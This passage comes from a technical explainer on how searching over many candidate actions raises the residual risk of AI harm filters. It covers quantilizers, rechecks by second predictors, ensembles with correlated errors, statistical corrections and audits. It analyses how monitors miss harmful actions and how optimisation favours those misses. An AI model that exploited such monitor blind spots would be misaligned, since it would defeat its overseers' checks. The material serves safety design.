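The possible gains and losses from selection also differ between mathematics and safety. When a model often gets questions wrong, a good scorer can help a lot. But if only 0.1% of the available actions are harmful, perfect selection can lower the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the worst possible selection among 100 candidates can raise it by more than nine percentage points. A search that is clearly worthwhile for mathematics problems could therefore not be worthwhile for safety, even with equally good scorers.

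A change large enough to matter for safety would also be hard to detect in experiments on quality. The accuracy changes that Huang and colleagues report on GSM8K have an uncertainty of one or two percentage points. An increase in serious harm from 0.1% to 1% of actions would be too small to detect with that uncertainty, although it is a tenfold increase in risk.

Best-of-N experiments also don't test the pass threshold, because best-of-N always returns an answer and uses only the ranking of the scores. Adding ten to every score wouldn't change which answer it picks, so Gao and colleagues could shift each scorer's ratings to average zero. In a filter with a fixed threshold, such a shift would change which actions pass.

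If the actor takes the most useful action that passes the filter, a reward model would supply the usefulness score. A more accurate reward model would not necessarily make the system safer, because if the harmful actions that the filter misses really are more useful than the harmless ones, the actor would choose them more reliably.

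## How can a designer limit residual risk as candidates increase?

The designer can cap the number of candidates, or have the system pick at random from the most useful tenth of them. If the designer knows what share of passing candidates is harmful, either method keeps the residual risk below a known limit, but it gives up some usefulness. A second predictor can reduce the risk further with less loss of usefulness, provided it catches the harmful actions that the first one missed. AI models often make the same mistakes, so the designer has to test whether the second predictor catches them among the actions the system chooses.

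As before, N is the number of candidates that pass the filter and p is the harmful share among them. The running example is the search for the most useful action, where p is 0.12% and the residual risk is 13% at N = 1,000.

### Fewer candidates or a stricter filter

Choosing among N passing candidates can multiply the harmful share, p, by at most N. To keep the residual risk within a target r, the designer therefore needs p to be at most r/N. In the running example, a target of 1% allows up to eight candidates. Such a small pool makes the chosen action less useful, since the best of eight harmless candidates has an average usefulness of 1.42, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

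A designer can instead keep a large N and tighten the threshold. The better the predictor separates harmful from harmless candidates, the fewer harmless actions this blocks. Suppose the predictor's log-odds estimates are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups. The table shows what a 1% target then requires, starting from the usual miss rate of 2% and false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Passing candidates, N | Largest p allowed | Miss rate needed | Resulting false-alarm rate |
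|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.12% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.006% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 90% |

If a task has many harmless solutions, the proposer can make up for the false alarms by generating more candidates. If the task has only one, a 70% false-alarm rate means the system abstains 70% of the time.

A stricter threshold can't remove a blind spot. Suppose 0.01% of all candidates are harmful but get the lowest harm estimates, so they pass at any threshold. The threshold for N = 1,000 lets through about 28% of candidates, so these harmful ones make up 0.035% of those that pass. This raises the ceiling on the risk from 1% to about 30%.

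Confirming such a low p also takes a lot of data. For 95% confidence, the designer needs about 3N/r passing examples, none of them harmful, which is 30,000 for N = 100 and a target of r = 1%.

If the designer can't fix the number of attempts in advance, they can tighten the limit on each attempt as the search continues. To keep the total risk below a target r, they can limit the chance that attempt *i* is harmful and passes the filter to r/(i(i + 1)). These limits add up to less than r however long the search lasts. If r is 1%, the limit is 0.5% for the first attempt and about 0.009% for the tenth.

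Tasks with no safe solution need a separate safeguard because the danger there comes from the number of candidates generated. The filter blocks nearly all of these candidates, so the system can treat the rejections as a warning. Suppose it generates ten candidates and abstains unless at least five pass. With a 2% miss rate and independent errors, it would act on fewer than one in a million of these tasks, compared with 18% if a single pass were enough. In the earlier example of partly shared errors, requiring five passes lowers the rate from 9% to 0.3%. If the errors are fully shared, the rate is 2% under either rule.

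This safeguard rarely stops ordinary tasks. If all ten candidates are harmless and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the system abstains by mistake about once in 7,000 tasks. But it would abandon a task that has only one or two safe solutions, even when the proposer has found one.

### Picking at random from the most useful candidates

A quantilizer ranks actions by usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main result, which is that the expected harm from picking from the top 10% is at most ten times that from picking from the whole distribution.

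The same limit applies to harm. With N passing candidates, the pool contains Np harmful ones on average. The system picks among the top qN, so it picks any given candidate with probability at most 1/(qN). Therefore

residual risk ≤ Np × 1/(qN) = p/q.

With p = 0.12% and q = 10%, the risk is at most about 1.2% whether 100 candidates pass or a million, because N cancels out. In the running example, the risk is about 0.9% for a large pool.

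The average usefulness of a harmless choice is then 1.75. Taking the best of 16 candidates gives about the same usefulness with a slightly higher risk, 1.1%. Taylor showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

Quantilizing can also help an actor that takes the action rated safest. In the earlier blind-spot example, an actor that picks the candidate rated safest out of 1,000 executes a harmful action 63% of the time. If it instead picks at random from the 10% rated safest, it executes a harmful action about 1% of the time, and it still avoids nearly all the harmful actions that the predictor can recognise.

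The guarantee depends on the pool. If training has raised p to 13%, as in the earlier trained-proposer example, ten times p exceeds 100%, so the limit guarantees nothing. A very small q doesn't help much either, because with q = 0.1%, the harmful candidates in the running example could fill the whole top fraction. MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit can multiply across steps, so a harmful three-step plan could become 1,000 times as likely if the system picks from the top 10% at each step. Choosing among complete plans keeps the factor at ten.

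*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey splits an action's performance into a reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part that only human demonstrations convey. A quantilizer has the best guarantee if the hidden part has an upper limit. Harm meets this condition, because the best an action can do is cause none. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the demonstrations has a guarantee.

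Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Each agent received a flawed reward, such as how far the robot leaned forward. Agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited the flaws on all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task, which imitated the top 1% of demonstrations, clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. This may be because the trained quantilizers were only approximations of true ones. The evidence for the mathematical limit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that quantilizing performs well in practice.

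### Rechecking the chosen action

A second predictor can check only the action that wins the search, which adds one evaluation per task. In the running example at N = 1,000, 13% of the winners are harmful. Suppose the second predictor also has a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, with errors independent of the first predictor's and of usefulness. It passes 2% of the harmful winners and 90% of the harmless ones, so the residual risk falls to 0.3%. The system abstains on about 21% of tasks.

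If the AI moves on to the next most useful candidate instead, it abstains much less often and the risk stays at about 0.3%. But on a task with no safe solution, each move to another candidate is another retry.

The residual risk depends mainly on how often the second predictor misses harmful actions that have already passed the first and won the search. If it misses half of them, the residual risk is about 8%. If it misses all of them, the risk is 14%, slightly higher than with no recheck, because the recheck still blocks some harmless actions. A designer who tests the second predictor on ordinary harmful examples could measure a 2% miss rate in each case.

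Shared training data makes this kind of overlap likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. Replacing both predictors with better models could therefore lower each one's miss rate but make the second less useful as a check on the first.

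Buying the second predictor from another company may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language-model judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures overstate how much the models share avoidable mistakes, because when an unlikely event happens, it counts as an error for every forecaster who correctly called it unlikely.

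### Ensembles of predictors

An ensemble combines the scores of several models, and early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained sets of five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They chose among up to 12,500 answers and used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality.

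They tried taking the average of the five scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With the lowest score or the penalty, quality did not decline as the number of answers grew. With the plain average, it did decline when they flipped a quarter of the training labels. The equivalent cautious rules for harm estimates are to use the highest estimate or to add a penalty for disagreement to the average. Using the highest estimate resembles the earlier Bayesian rule of taking the maximum over plausible theories, but all five trained models may omit the theory that matters.

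Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times for each task. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models.

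But the ensembles did not eliminate the problem. When the researchers trained language models against them, the summaries became too short if the ensemble rewarded factual accuracy and too long if it rewarded quality. All the members shared the error, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used the same model to define true quality and to label the training data. Their ensemble results are therefore good evidence about random differences between predictors but weak evidence about errors that all the predictors share.

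Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

If a harm filter blocks any action that at least one predictor flags, a single correct predictor can stop a harmful action, but the filter also blocks more harmless ones. With 15 predictors that each block 10% of harmless actions independently, only 21% of harmless actions would pass. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score, which is equivalent to this rule, generally worked less well than their other ways of combining scores.

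*Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated, but no single fixed rule it tested works best for every pattern of shared errors. Ensembles also use more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explores estimating uncertainty from a single reward model.

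### Softer selection

A system can also favour high-scoring candidates without always taking the top one. Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called inference-time pessimism. It gives each candidate a weight:

weight = (score − cut-off)/β, or zero if the score is below the cut-off.

The designer sets β, which controls how cautious the rule is. The algorithm then finds the cut-off that makes the average weight equal to one and accepts candidates with probability proportional to their weights.

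For example, suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8 and the largest weight is 10, so no candidate is more than about ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random. For a large pool, this rule therefore has the same 1.2% ceiling in the running example as a quantilizer with q = 10%.

The researchers' guarantee concerns average quality. For a fixed β, the upper bound on the loss does not grow with N once N is large enough. With the best β, the loss is proportional to the scorer's error ε, while best-of-N cannot in general do better than a loss proportional to ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.001, these values are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Achieving the smaller loss requires a larger pool, since the number of candidates needed grows roughly as 1/ε. The designer also has to choose β, and the best value depends on quantities that are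 usually unknown.

In tests with 8,192 answers to GSM8K questions, the benefit of the pessimistic rule depended on the scorer. For Phi-3-Mini, the rule raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weakest scorer, which was within the margin of error, while best-of-N lowered it. With the strongest scorer, the rule raised accuracy by 12.4%, about the same as best-of-N. The researchers used the best β they found in each case, so a designer who had to guess β might do worse.

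The gentler rule that Khalaf and colleagues tested, soft best-of-N, picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches best-of-N as λ grows. If the scores are percentiles and λ is 10, even the top candidates in a large pool are only about ten times as likely to be picked as under a random choice. This limit doesn't hold if the scores have no upper bound, because a single extreme overestimate can still dominate the choice.

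They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each task and takes the highest-scoring one. If the average number is 10, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with known scores and true quality to find the setting at which average quality stops rising. This works well if quality has a single peak and the sample represents later use. If harms are rare and the sample has no examples from the predictor's blind spot, HedgeTune would choose a setting that is too aggressive.

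### Statistical corrections for selected options

Conformal selection, developed by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès, screens many candidates using a predictor and a set of labelled cases. For a harm filter, it would use the labelled cases to estimate how rarely a harmful action gets a harm score as low as each candidate's, and pass the candidates for which this is rare enough. It controls the false discovery rate, which here is the expected harmful share of the passing candidates.

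If the actor then picks a passing candidate at random, the chance of harm is at most the controlled rate. If it picks the most useful of N passing candidates, the chance can be up to N times that rate, because a single harmful candidate is only 1/N of the pool but may be the most useful. A designer who wants a residual risk below 1% with 100 passing candidates would therefore have to control the rate at 0.01%.

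The method assumes that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. A proposer that learns from rejections breaks this assumption.

Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, can control the risk of the chosen action directly. The designer lists possible settings, such as combinations of threshold and N, and runs the complete system on labelled tasks with each one. The method keeps only the settings whose risk a statistical test shows to be below the target, with a stated chance of error. It assumes that the labelled tasks are independent draws from the same distribution as the deployment tasks.

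To show with 95% confidence that one setting's risk is below 1%, the designer needs to run 299 tasks and see no harm. Testing 20 settings at once with a standard correction raises this to 597 tasks per setting. If the designer instead tests the settings in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first one that causes harm, 299 tasks are enough for each setting that passes.

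*Valuing Winners* distinguishes two errors that a designer might want to correct. Suppose the chosen action has an estimated harm of 0.5% and a true harm of 2%, while the safest available action has a true harm of 1%. The estimate is 1.5 percentage points below the true harm of the chosen action and 0.5 points below that of the safest action. The difference between these errors, one point, is the regret. If the filter uses a fixed threshold, the designer mainly needs to correct the first error.

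In the paper's simulations, cross-fitting (a form of the data splitting described earlier) removed bias best when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was best when they were very different. The correction methods assume repeated measurements of each option, which a designer rarely has for a single candidate action but can collect for a few versions of the whole system.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) offers a correction that doesn't require splitting the data. It calculates how much a decision's performance is overstated when measured on the same data used to choose it, and subtracts that bias. In an example with 40 investments and 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic, while the corrected estimate identified the best setting. The correction assumes independent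 samples from the true distribution and a known cost function. It removes average bias but does not limit the chance of a harmful choice, so it is more useful for tuning a filter than for approving an action.

### Auditing the chosen actions

An audit of chosen actions needs far fewer labels than an audit of passing candidates. Suppose the system searches 1,000 passing candidates for each action it chooses, and the designer wants 95% confidence that the residual risk is below 1%. Checking 299 chosen actions and finding no harm is enough. With the N-fold ceiling, the designer would have to check about 300,000 passing candidates and find none harmful to reach the same conclusion. The audit of chosen actions still requires 299 full searches, but experts only have to judge the action chosen in each.

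The audit has to use the same proposer, usefulness score, threshold and N as the deployed system. It also has to judge what the actions do, for example by running them in an isolated copy of the system. Relying on a second model's opinion instead would bring back the problem of shared errors.

Audit results can suffer from the optimizer's curse too. Suppose a designer tries 20 settings that each have a true risk of 1%, and audits 100 actions for each. At least one setting will almost certainly show no harm. If the designer deploys that setting, it needs another audit on new actions.

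Auditing during deployment can catch changes in risk, but only after some harm has occurred. If 1% of executed actions are harmful and auditors check a random 5% of all actions, they will find the first harmful one after 2,000 actions on average, when the system will have executed about 20 harmful actions. If a harm must never happen, the audit has to take place before the actions have real effects. Auditors can find problems sooner by checking more of the actions that are unusually useful or that followed many rejections, but they then have to weight the results to keep the overall risk estimate unbiased.

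### What the remedies cost

The remedies do different things under the three selection rules. Audits work the same way for all of them.

| Remedy | Any action that passes | Action rated safest | Most useful action that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on candidates | Limits retries on tasks with no safe solution | Limits exposure to a blind spot, but weakens protection against ordinary errors | Keeps risk below N × p |
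| Stricter threshold | Lowers risk at any N, except from a blind spot | Makes the system abstain more, but doesn't change the ranking | Lowers risk, but must tighten as N grows |
| Random pick from the top fraction q | Unnecessary if the choice is already random | Limits a blind spot to 1/q times its share | Keeps risk below p/q at any N |
| Second predictor | Helps if it catches the first one's misses | Helps if it doesn't share the blind spot | Helps if it catches the most useful misses |

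The next table gives approximate figures for the running example, assuming an ordinary task with many harmless solutions. The starting point is a search among 1,000 passing candidates.

| Remedy | Residual risk | Usefulness of a harmless choice | Share of tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 3.2 | Almost none |
| Cap of eight candidates | 0.7% | 1.4 | Almost none |
| Stricter threshold, with 70% false alarms | 0.1% | 3.2 | Almost none, but needs three times as many proposals |
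| Random pick from the top 10% | 0.9% | 1.8 | Almost none |
| Recheck with independent errors | 0.3% | 3.2 | 21% |
| Recheck that misses half the harmful winners | 8% | 3.2 | 15% |

The stricter threshold looks best here because the example assumes that the predictor has no blind spot and that its estimates are normally distributed far into the tail. The cap and the random pick give up more usefulness, but their limits on risk hold without either assumption as long as p is correct.

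Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is. The recheck makes the system abandon about 9% of tasks that it would have completed harmlessly. If the recheck's errors are independent, it also prevents harm on nearly 13% of tasks, so abstaining is worthwhile whenever the damage from a harm exceeds about 0.7 times the value of a completed task. If the recheck misses half the harmful winners, that threshold rises to about 1.4 times. If it misses all of them, abandoning those tasks brings no benefit.
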